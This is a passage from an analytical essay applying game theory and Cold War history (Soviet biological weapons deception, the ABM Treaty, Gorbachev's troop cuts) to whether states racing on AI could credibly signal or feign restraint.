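All these calculations assume a known risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows the true figure, and states act on the risk they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The running example switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when a lone racer's risk is about 13%, and well-informed people could easily put the risk above or below that.

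Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way. If they don't, the less worried country can decide the outcome for both. Suppose country A's leaders believe the risks are 20% and 25%, while country B's believe they are 5% and 10%. B sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. A would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict that B will race, so it races too. B expects a payoff of 2.5 and A expects −1.25.

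Suspicion alone can have the same effect. Suppose both governments believe the higher figures, but A thinks there is a 45% chance that B's leaders believe the lower ones and will race regardless. A then puts the chance that B holds back at 55% at most, below the 58% it needs. A races, and B may do the same for the same reason. For both to hold back, each government has to believe that the danger is serious and that the other believes it too.

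The governments may also value winning differently. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may focus more on spreading AI through its economy. If B valued winning at only 6, it would hold back with risks of 5% and 10%, provided it trusted A to hold back too. But if A still valued winning at 10, it would race anyway. A's ambition would then be the obstacle to restraint, even if A's officials talked about B's ambition instead.

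Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to their self-interest than most people assume. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is fairly weak evidence about what the two governments that matter most believe now. A government can easily sign a declaration, whatever it thinks of the risk, and two of the main polls surveyed the general public in the United States. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

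An analyst predicting what a state will do needs that state's own estimate of the risk, including what it expects to happen if it races alone. Advice to a government should instead rest on the best available estimate of the true risk. If the danger is much greater than leaders think, they may act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when their real interests are those of a stag hunt. Better inspections would then help little until the leaders revised their estimate of the danger.

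## Working out what a racing state gains by looking cooperative

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A has a motive to race while appearing to hold back. With risks of 5% and 10%, A's payoff is 2.5 in an open race and 8.5 if it promises to hold back, B believes it, and A races anyway.

### Deception, hedging and open competition

A state that talks about restraint while it goes on building may be feigning cooperation, promising restraint that it doesn't intend to show. It may instead be hedging, if it means to keep its promise but holds on to resources such as spare chips and trained staff so that it can race if the other side cheats. It may also negotiate sincerely about one matter while competing openly over another, as Washington and Beijing have done by negotiating over AI in military decisions while competing over chips. An outsider can easily mistake hedging for deception, since a state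 might keep an idle data centre for either reason.

A state can deceive without lying. In *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer distinguishes lying from spinning, which means stressing convenient facts, and from concealment, which means withholding inconvenient ones. A government that announces the end of one military AI project and says nothing about another is concealing. If it wants its rival to conclude that all such work has stopped, it is also lying by Mearsheimer's definition, which includes arranging true facts to suggest a falsehood.

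### What a state can gain

A racing state that looks cooperative gains most from its rival's restraint. If B slows down because it believes that A has, A's payoff rises by 6. A gets this gain only if B's decision depends on what A promises. If B had already decided to stop, or would race anyway, A gains nothing by promising.

Looking cooperative can also protect a state while it is vulnerable. If A seems close to a decisive strategic advantage, B may attack its data centres, as Katzke and Futerman warn, or other states may pool their chips and researchers against it. The danger is greatest before the project succeeds, so a promise that holds rivals off for a year may be enough, even if B later sees through it. China faced a similar danger during its border conflict with the Soviet Union, which peaked in 1969. Soviet officials asked foreigners how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear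 sites. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks these threats probably led China to reduce its border provocations and agree to talks. This was not a feint, because China hadn't promised to stop building nuclear weapons, but the talks eased the danger while its weapons programme continued.

A state that depends on its rivals for technology has reason to seem harmless until it can do without them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly made this argument to the Politburo in 1971, when colleagues objected to better relations with the West. Zilinskas quotes him as saying, "We need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology." Brezhnev added that large military programmes would continue, and that by the mid-1980s the country could return to a more aggressive foreign policy. In AI, a racing state needs advanced chips,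 which few companies can make, as well as foreign researchers and customers, and other governments find it easier to cut the state off if it openly says it is racing.

Third countries can host data centres, buy one side's models and decide whether to join export controls, and they may prefer the great power that looks more responsible. Soviet leaders cared about looking responsible long before the Cold War. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first. According to Zilinskas, the civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion, because the Soviet Union was presenting such weapons as something only ruthless capitalist states possessed.

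A state that joins negotiations can also influence the rules. It may seek limits that hurt its rival more, or wording that makes its own cheating hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the final text of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and transferring such weapons. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification, according to University of Maryland slides (2013) on the history of the Soviet programme. Both omissions suited a state that meant to cheat. But the United States, which was giving up its own biological weapons, agreed to them too, so weak wording does not prove bad faith.

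The last incentive is public opinion at home. Voters who fear AI or resent its cost may tolerate a large programme more readily if their government is also holding talks. Mearsheimer found that leaders seem more inclined to lie to their own people than to other countries, so a rival may not be the main audience for an offer. Domestic motives can also produce sincere offers. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) recounts that President Lyndon Johnson sought a treaty with Moscow partly because he wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone.

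A state that really holds back can expect most of the same benefits as one that only pretends to: safety from attack, access to chips, goodwill abroad, influence over the rules and calm at home. These benefits give both kinds of state a reason to offer cooperation, so they are little help in judging whether an offer is sincere. The state that pretends also gains the chance to race while its rival holds back.

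### When the feint is worth the risk

That extra gain comes with a risk of exposure. Suppose that if B discovers the deception it starts racing too, and that sanctions and lost reputation cost A a further 2. A then gets 0.5 instead of the 2.5 it would have had from an open race. If q is the chance of exposure, the feint is worth

8.5(1 − q) + 0.5q = 8.5 − 8q

Real cooperation is worth 6 to A, so feigning beats it when q is below about 31%. Feigning beats open racing when q is below 75%. Between these figures, A prefers real cooperation to feigning, and feigning to open racing.

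The thresholds depend on the penalty:

| Penalty for exposure | Feigning beats real cooperation if the chance of exposure is below | Feigning beats open racing if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 75% |
| 6 | 21% | 50% |

If a racing state faces no penalty for being caught, it risks nothing by falsely promising to cooperate, because the worst outcome is the race it would have had anyway.

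Real cooperation is worth 6 to A only if B is sincere. If A expects B to cheat, keeping the pact is worth only −1, so A may feign cooperation too. The calculation also holds only if exposure comes early enough for B to catch up. If B finds out only after A has won, A suffers the penalty but keeps its victory, for a total of 6.5, which is still more than the 6 from real cooperation. So q is the chance of exposure in time for B to catch up.

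None of this applies in the stag hunt, where even a feint that nobody discovers is worth less than mutual restraint.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972 and then ran a biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes it as the largest such programme any nation has undertaken.

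The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. At some point between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders instead decided to begin a second generation of weapons, using genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat. A secret order of 1971 provided for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to the defence ministry. When Moscow ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it told other countries that it had no biological weapons. Soviet leaders had decided to expand the programme before they signed the convention, so their promise was insincere when they made it.

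Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps 15,000 more in the defence ministry's own facilities. The Spectator (1993) gave a lower figure of 25,000 for Biopreparat. According to Davis, civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. It provided a cover story for neighbours, while many of the staff were told a different one, that the research was defensive. According to the Maryland slides, only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute, were cleared to know its offensive purpose. One senior scientist doubted that the others could have failed to guess it.

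The motives are harder to establish, because the archives are closed. Zilinskas identifies several that probably worked together. The general staff saw new pathogens as a possible advantage in a war with the United States or China. The armed forces habitually matched any new Western technology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which lagged behind the West, and found that the leadership would pay for weapons. The programme also had a good chance of staying secret, which corresponds to a low q in the example.

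Distrust also played a part. Soviet officials were unimpressed by Nixon's decision, and the KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were carrying on in secret. Washington's disinformation campaign of the late 1960s, which implied that it had a hidden biological weapons programme, may have encouraged this belief. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". According to the Maryland slides, no available Politburo document mentions it, so its influence remains unproven. An offensive realist can cite the opportunity that Nixon's decision created, and a defensive realist the fear that he was lying. Leitenberg and Zilinskas don't consider the question settled.

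The first serious leak came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts how Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof. The National Security Archive notes that outsiders could not establish how much anthrax had escaped, or whether the dead numbered fewer than a hundred or closer to a thousand.

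The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin documents to show what followed. The American and British ambassadors protested privately on 14 May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

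The deception therefore lasted about 18 years, under a treaty without verification. Exposure also did Moscow surprisingly little harm. According to the Maryland slides, London and Washington wanted to settle the matter quietly, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who was facing a crisis at home. This case is closer to the first row of the table than the second. A state's threat to punish cheating is less credible when that state needs the cheater's cooperation on other matters.

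It is much less clear that the Soviet Union gained anything. The United States had given up its weapons before Moscow signed, so the false promise did not cause that restraint, though it may have helped to prevent a new American programme. As Zilinskas points out, a secret weapon can't deter anyone. According to the Maryland slides, the stockpiled agents were all of the older kind, plans for delivering them seem to have been weak, and the newer agents were ready only around 1990, shortly before the state collapsed. Davis reports that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such system was ever completed for the SS-18, one of the missiles he mentions. The case is strong evidence that a great power will feign cooperation on a vast scale, but it does little to show that the state benefits from doing so.

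The Soviet and Russian governments were also divided over what to disclose. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing a little information about Sverdlovsk, but the defence minister objected and the diplomats withdrew the idea. Hoffman concludes that officials lied to one another as well as to foreigners, including in a memo to Gorbachev. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and signed a statement promising access to military laboratories, but Western inspectors never got in. Zilinskas blames resistance from the defence ministry, while the Maryland slides also raise doubts about whether Yeltsin was ever serious. An analyst may therefore meet diplomats who believe their own assurances because they do not know what another ministry is building.

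### Competing within the rules

A state can also gain an advantage from an agreement without breaking it. Maurer argues that governments pursue arms control for several purposes at once, which can include disarming, stabilising the balance of forces, and improving their own position. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles.

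Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought that better American electronics and computing would eventually produce a system the Soviets couldn't match. In 1969 Laird proposed a dozen sites. The Senate approved funds for the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie, and the two men concluded that Congress would pay for just two sites in the near future. They then began to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the level that American politics imposed on the United States.

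In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each side to one or two missile-defense sites, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle of low limits. Laird and Packard regretted the offer when Congress began to seem more willing to fund missile defense. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and later it sought thousands of interceptors for the United States while the Soviets kept a single site around Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, judged that Moscow would accept only equal limits, and the treaty allowed each side two sites.

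The treaty set equal limits for both sides, but American officials supported it for different reasons. Some wanted stability and saw it as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while others wanted an advantage and saw it as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. The treaty permitted some testing and research into more exotic defences, and it let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In 2001 the United States announced that it was withdrawing.

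The exception for testing also made the treaty harder to verify. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating because they wanted to keep America's testing facilities. A state that resists strict inspection may therefore be protecting a permitted activity it values rather than planning to break the agreement.

Historians disagree about how far this competitive purpose guided Nixon. Maurer's later book, *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that steering competition towards areas of American strength was a central aim of the talks. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze, presents Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal to improve relations and caring little about its details. Maurer's own evidence supports both views to some extent. In 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement might at worst preserve equality and at best preserve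 an American edge, while Laird had a more definite plan for gaining that edge.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* concludes that the companion agreement on offensive missiles spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up of strategic weapons.

Maurer gives several explanations for why a rival would sign a treaty designed to disadvantage it. One side may trick the other, or a weak leader may need a diplomatic success at home. The two sides may also want different things. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States could have ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, but it agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage near home. Finally, both sides may sign sincerely because each expects the long run to favour it, though one of them will turn out to be wrong.

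Maurer has since drawn three rules for Washington from this history, set out in NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*. Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals keep an advantage in weapons it doesn't want. A leading AI state that followed this advice might accept limits on deploying military systems while refusing any on research or training. It could then increase its lead without breaking any promise, so a rival would be right to ask what the agreement left out.

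### Why states seldom lie to each other

Mearsheimer found that leaders rarely lie to other states, even though feigning cooperation can be attractive. He had expected such lies to be common when he began *Why Leaders Lie*, but he had to search hard for cases, and his chapter on them includes almost all that he could identify. Even bluffing in negotiations proved rare. In his account, before the Iraq War of 2003, Saddam Hussein told the truth when he said he had no weapons of mass destruction, while senior American officials lied to their own public about how certain they were that he had them.

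This is awkward for a simple realist prediction, especially coming from the leading offensive realist, but his explanation is itself realist. Leaders don't trust their rivals' word on important matters, and a lie gains nothing if nobody believes it. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Why Leaders Lie*, adds that states judge each other by military capabilities, which they can check more easily than intentions.

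In the running example, suppose B believes A's promise only 10% of the time and otherwise races from the start. If the chance of exposure is 20%, a believed feint is worth 6.9 to A, which is 4.4 more than an open race. With only a 10% chance of being believed, A gains just 0.44 on average by trying. The burden of building false fronts and keeping thousands of people quiet could easily outweigh that gain.

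Leaders also get caught lying. Mearsheimer writes that avoiding detection is often difficult, and that leaders who want to deceive another country usually prefer spin or concealment, with lying "the option of last resort". International Affairs Review's *Book Review* (2011), summarising his argument, notes that exposure can damage relations. A description of Mearsheimer's book on the bookseller's site yeo.ro gives two examples. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the size of the Soviet missile force and set off an American build-up. Dwight Eisenhower lied about spy flights over the Soviet Union in 1960, and his exposure wrecked a coming summit.

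The finding that governments rarely lie to each other deserves some weight, but it covers all their statements, most of which offer little reward for lying. The analyst is asking about agreements on decisive weapons, where the reward is much larger and lies may not be rare. Mearsheimer says he did not test his claims systematically, and successful lies may never reach the historical record. Maurer mentions that Germany and Japan both cheated on arms limits between the world wars.

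The result also depends on the definition. In *The Bodyguard of Lies*, a review of the book, the philosopher Dworkin observes that counting every form of deception would produce far more cases. He recalls that Britain hid its development of the tank in the First World War by claiming that the machines were for carrying water. A state might be able to hide an AI programme just by staying silent. Mearsheimer thinks the audience can counter concealment by asking direct questions, which force the other side to tell the truth or risk a lie, but he concedes that people don't always know what to ask.

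### Whether companies make deception harder

The Soviet programme belonged entirely to the state, whereas companies do much of the world's AI development and sell the results. This makes progress easier for outsiders to track. Customers can test a new model the day it appears, employees change jobs and talk, and companies seeking investors have reason to advertise their progress. If a government promised a general slowdown and its companies kept releasing much better models, everyone would see it. Exposure might also do more damage, because foreign governments could close their markets to those companies.

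But commercial activity also gives a secret project excellent cover. Biopreparat had to maintain a civilian front, which was about 15% of its work. An AI company's civilian business is real and may be most of what it does, so a military training run could use the same building, chips and staff without arousing suspicion. The company also chooses which models to release. It could keep a better one for its government, and only a small group would need to know what that model was for.

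Private ownership of AI companies also makes a government's intentions harder to judge. A government can promise restraint in its own laboratories while companies race on, and then say that it doesn't control them. The rival faces the same AI systems whether the government planned this division of labour or sincerely wants restraint but can't make the companies comply, as may have happened with Yeltsin and his generals.

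Sticher argues that AI will ultimately give decision-makers better information about what their adversaries intend and do, which would make feigning harder. But Alexopoulos, in a university thesis, argues that AI's opacity and its mix of civilian and military uses make the security dilemma worse, which would make feigning easier. The two arguments concern different things, since AI may help an intelligence agency sort through satellite images and intercepted messages while the purpose of a particular model remains obscure.

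The answer probably depends on what a state has promised. It would struggle to fake a halt to all training of larger models, since thousands of people at well-known companies would have to stop work they had been doing in public. It could much more easily fake a promise about how its armed forces use a model, or about what it trains for its own agencies. The chance of such cheating being exposed in time could well be below 31%. A government that meant to cheat would therefore have good reason to offer limits on use and resist limits on training. But an honest competitor might make the same offer, as the ABM Treaty shows.

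## Telling a sincere offer from a feigned one

When state B offers to hold back, state A has to judge how likely B is to do so. In the stag hunt with risks of 20% and 25%, A should hold back only if it puts that chance above 58%. If its initial estimate is lower, A needs evidence that B will hold back, and B's promise provides very little.

### Why a promise proves so little

A statement is cheap talk if it is equally easy for sincere and insincere speakers to make. Promises of restraint are usually cheap talk, because B gains from A's restraint whether or not B itself plans to race, and can use the same words in either case.

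Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much A can learn. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is sincere. Out of 100 rivals like B, A would expect 40 to be sincere and 60 to be feigning.

- If all 100 would make the same statement, hearing it leaves the chance at 40%.
- If all the sincere rivals and half the feigners would perform some act, 40 of the 70 rivals who perform it are sincere. The chance rises to 57%, just short of what A needs.
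- If only a quarter of the feigners would perform it, 40 of 55 are sincere. The chance rises to 73%, and A can hold back.

More generally, if a share s of sincere states and a share f of feigners would perform the act, the chance that a state performing it is sincere is

0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6f)

Only the ratio of s to f matters. If an act is so risky that just half of sincere states and a quarter of feigners would attempt it, seeing it should raise A's estimate of the chance of sincerity only to 57%. Not seeing it is also weak evidence, since A should still put that chance at 31%.

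Two acts that each deter half the feigners would raise A's confidence that the offer is sincere from 40% to 73%, if feigners who would perform the first act are no more likely than other feigners to perform the second. If the same 30 feigners would perform both, the second act adds no evidence. Ten declarations of good intentions are therefore about as informative as one, since a feigner willing to make the first would probably make the rest.

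These figures assume that a sincere B will hold back. B will hold back only if it trusts A, so A may have to send signals of its own.

Talk still has some uses. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They regard diplomatic assurances as weak evidence, but think regular talks can shift a rival's beliefs a little and give both sides a place to negotiate commitments that require more sacrifice. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats the promises as a base for further steps.

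### Which costs count as evidence

A costly signal is an act that is harder for an insincere state to take than for a sincere one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can sink costs by doing something immediately expensive, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish the government for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands. He noted that real leaders don't always behave this way, but left the reason open.

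In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that Fearon's distinction combines the question of when a state incurs a cost with the question of whether that cost depends on what the state does later. Separating the two questions gives four kinds of cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggested AI examples of each in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

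| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building large testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test models |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

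In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs did so only when they were high.

Fearon and Quek mostly had threats in mind, where a state wants to look willing to fight. Reassurance is harder, because the state that most wants to look harmless may be the one planning an attack. Patell and Guest show that sunk costs can then fail completely as a signal. Suppose a rival will attack A's AI projects unless it is convinced that A is restrained, and that A would lose 10 in the attack. If A is restrained, it would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the attack. If A is aggressive and expects to gain another 8 by dominating the rival later, it would accept up to 18. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too.

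This result reverses when the sincere state gains more from being believed, as it does in the running example. A sincere B that puts the risks at 20% and 25% goes from −1.25 in a mutual race to 6 under mutual restraint, a gain of 7.25. A feigner that puts them at 5% and 10% goes from 2.5 to 8.5, a gain of 6. A sacrifice worth between 6 and 7.25 would therefore prove sincerity, though it would use up most of the sincere state's gain. Large spending on safety is evidence of sincerity only if a racing state would not have spent the money too.

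Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or acts that carry meaning only because both sides understand them in the same way, and a deceiver can send them as easily as an honest state. Indices are behaviour that observers believe is tied too closely to a state's abilities or intentions for the state to fake easily. A communiqué on responsible AI is a signal, while the electricity a data centre draws is an index of how much computing it does. But a state that knows its rival is watching an index has reason to manipulate it, for instance by moving the work to a site the rival doesn't know about.

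### How large a gesture has to be

The central result of political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other with friendly gestures if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of his model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or compete. Each state gets 0 if both compete and −1 if it cooperates alone. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, as in a stag hunt. For a hostile state those two payoffs are reversed, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A factor, α, multiplies the payoffs of the first meeting, which can matter more or less than the second.

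Let t be the chance each state gives the other of being benign. A state that cooperates in the first meeting hopes to win a benign partner's cooperation in the second, which is worth 2t on average to either type. For a hostile state, cooperating first costs α compared with competing. For a benign state it costs only α(1 − 2t), because it doesn't mind giving up the chance to exploit its partner. When t is below one half, the gesture therefore separates the two types if α lies between

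2t and 2t / (1 − 2t)

Below this range, hostile states make the gesture too, so that they can exploit their partner when more is at stake. Above it, even benign states are afraid to make it. If t is 40%, the first meeting has to be between 0.8 and 4 times as important as the second. If t is 10%, it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times as important.

However little states trust each other, some range of gesture sizes will work, which is why Kydd thinks sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. States that see only a 10% chance that the other is sincere have to start with a small gesture and judge its size almost exactly, and for AI nobody knows how to quantify either the gesture or what comes after it.

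### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth of the total, whether or not the West did the same. It would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) show how he reached the decision and how Washington reacted.

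The cuts reduced the forces that NATO feared most, those that could invade Western Europe. A government that planned to attack would have been giving up forces it needed. For Gorbachev, much of the risk was political. He did not give the Politburo the numbers, and an aide noted that he was visibly nervous when he raised the idea in front of the defence minister. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him that many officers would have to retire early or move into temporary housing. The government never fully followed Chernyaev's advice on accommodating them, and the Archive links the resulting anger in the military to the attempted coup of August 1991.

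The cuts were also small enough for the Soviet Union to risk. Its conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's afterwards, according to an introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. In Kydd's terms, a cautious but sincere state could therefore risk such cuts, though a sceptic could answer that an insincere one could too.

A better argument for scepticism was that the Soviet economy was struggling to support the armed forces. Doug MacEachin, the head of Soviet analysis at the CIA, had already predicted that Gorbachev would have to reduce the military's share of resources. A leader who wanted to repair the economy and then resume the contest might have made the same cuts, and Brezhnev had reportedly proposed a similar plan to his colleagues in 1971. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* advised American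 policymakers to allow for both a genuine accommodation and an attempt to divide the Western alliance.

The first American reactions were cautious. A senior Pentagon official called the move "promising" but wanted to study what lay behind it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (1988). Other military sources feared that the cuts would make NATO complacent. Allies had the same worry. In documents released by the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials complain that they would struggle to maintain defence spending if the public felt less threatened. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, opposed an early summit because he thought Gorbachev would use the good feeling to weaken Western resolve.

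Expectations had a lot to do with this. A few weeks before Gorbachev's speech, American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow would prefer mutual cuts, and that it might present a reorganisation of its forces as a reduction. MacEachin, who was testifying to senators while Gorbachev spoke, told them that if his analysts had predicted a week earlier that Moscow would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get a hearing for a forecast of 50,000 or 60,000.

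By April 1989 the analysts had formally split. Some saw Soviet policy as a tactical pause, while others saw a lasting change in how Moscow defined its interests. Analysts could reach either view from the same evidence if they started with different estimates of Soviet sincerity. Suppose they all agreed that every sincere Soviet leader would have made such cuts, and that a quarter of insincere ones would have made them to gain breathing space. An analyst who had put the chance of sincerity at 20% would now put it at 50%, and one who had started at 50% would now be at 80%.

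The Archive concludes that the optimists were right and that the delay set back arms reductions by at least a year. In its view, a treaty to halve strategic nuclear weapons was achievable in early 1989, but the two countries did not sign it until 1991. The Archive bases this judgement on Soviet papers that nobody in Washington could read at the time.

Gorbachev was sincere, but he made his offer harder to believe by concealing facts that he feared would discredit him. In November 1988 he told the Politburo that if the Soviet Union published its real military spending, which he put at more than twice America's, its new foreign policy would "go to hell". His government was also still running the secret biological weapons programme. An American would have been right to trust him on tanks but not on biological weapons, so an analyst should estimate sincerity separately for each promise.

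### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that signals can ever give great powers enough confidence about each other's intentions. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that reliable information about those intentions is extraordinarily hard to get. He cites the end of the Cold War as evidence, because Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other between 1985 and 1990 and kept competing. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, warns that the same uncertainty could draw Washington and Beijing into an arms race.

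Rosato and other offensive realists also think that in practice no gesture falls within Kydd's range, an objection Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem". If a state feels threatened, any gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to make. If it feels safe, a hostile state in the same position can safely make the same gesture. Intentions can also change, particularly under new leaders.

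*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015) is an exchange of letters in which Glaser and Kydd both respond to an earlier article by Rosato. Yoder and Haynes summarise the arguments Glaser and Kydd have made across their work. Kydd answers the Goldilocks problem by arguing that hostile states always give up more by cooperating than benign states do, because only hostile states want to exploit their partner. He concludes that some gesture must distinguish the two. Glaser's reply follows from his case for restraint. He argues that refusing to cooperate also has risks, so a rational state cannot simply assume the worst and ignore evidence to the contrary.

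Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's mechanism on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the two-round game for small sums of money. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the stakes in the first round were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

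But the students cooperated much less than his theory implies. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, benign pairs ended in conflict 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of how rational states should reason but may describe how people behave. Students playing for about a dollar a round are an imperfect guide to governments, though governments have more to lose and are unlikely to be more trusting.

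The disagreement is partly about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato is probably right that a state can't be nearly certain, but in the running example A needs only 58% confidence, and a signal that deters three-quarters of feigners is enough. If losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold rises to about 85%. A would then need an act that no more than about 12% of feigners would perform, which makes Rosato's pessimism much more persuasive.

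Kydd's mechanism doesn't solve the problem that intentions can change. Suppose a signal convinces A that there is a 73% chance that B's present government is sincere, but A also sees a 20% chance that an insincere one will replace it before the agreement has achieved its purpose. A's confidence that B will stay sincere for that long is then 58%. Patell and Guest call this change in intentions "type shift", and they note that growing power may make a state more aggressive.

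### What AI signals would cost each side

The table compares five ways a state could show that it means to hold back on AI. Its ratings are judgements based on the reasoning above, not measurements.

| Signal | Cost to a sincere state | Cost to an insincere state | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety tests | Some secrecy | About the same, since it chooses which models to show | Low |
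| Admitting inspectors | Military and commercial secrets | The same, plus the risk that they find its hidden project | High if they choose where to go |
| Delaying a training run | Time | Time it values more, unless it trains in secret | Moderate |
| Giving up a military use | A capability | Little, if it can restore the capability unseen | Low |
| Relaxing chip controls | Part of its lead | Part of a lead it values more | High, but only about its ambitions |

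A rival feigning cooperation can publish honest tests of the models it sells and stay silent about the ones it keeps. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how easily a developer could fake a signal, how the signal's meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes once there are incentives to send it. Published tests are weak evidence on the last point, because if publishing them brought goodwill or access to foreign markets, developers would publish whether or not they cared about safety.

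Accepting inspections is better evidence of sincerity because only a state feigning cooperation risks losing a hidden project. This advantage disappears if the host decides what the inspectors see. Patell and Guest add that a rival would want to know that there were no undisclosed systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the country. Refusing inspections is weaker evidence of a state's intent than accepting them, because sincere states also have secrets to protect.

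A delayed training run resembles the first meeting in Kydd's model. A week's delay would deter few states from feigning cooperation, while a sincere but frightened state might not risk a delay of two years. The main difficulty is that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a state has given anything up. A laboratory may announce a pause when its chips have arrived late or its last run has failed, and a state feigning cooperation may move the run to another building.

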